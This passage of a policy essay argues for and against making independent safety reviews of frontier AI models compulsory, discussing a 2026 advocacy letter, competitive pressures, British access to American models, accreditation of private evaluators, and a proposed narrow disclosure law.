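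The first argument for making outside checks compulsory is that a voluntary system never examines companies that don't cooperate. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests safeguards for developers and could gain work from such a law, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

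Competition is another reason to make outside review compulsory. A company that gives outsiders five weeks with its model may lose five weeks to a rival that doesn't. If every company had to allow the same time, none would fall behind the others by doing so. A requirement would also make it easier for reviewers to be blunt, since the company couldn't respond by withholding its next model.

The events of September showed that goodwill isn't enough, since the institute lost access it had come to depend on. But a British law might not have restored that access. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British order to share their models and a White House request not to, and as American companies, they would probably have found it easier to refuse the British. Access to American models depends on an understanding between the two governments as well as on the companies.

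Compulsory review also requires enough reviewers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute use Inspect, its free testing software, to help build a British industry of private evaluators, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms. This would reduce the demands on the institute and provide a substitute when it has to stop work. But if developers choose and pay the firms, they may prefer those that find the fewest problems. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the firms itself and charging developers a fee.

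The two approaches can be combined. A fairly narrow law could require a developer to give an approved reviewer the full justification before release, and to publish who tested the safeguards, for how long and whether anyone retested them after repairs. Neither requirement would write a particular test into law or reveal a working attack. Regular meetings, the sharing of early prototypes and the choice of attacks could remain voluntary, since these depend most on trust. The law would not settle who may stop a release. Giving the institute that power would probably change its role, because companies might show it much less if it could use what it saw to block a release.
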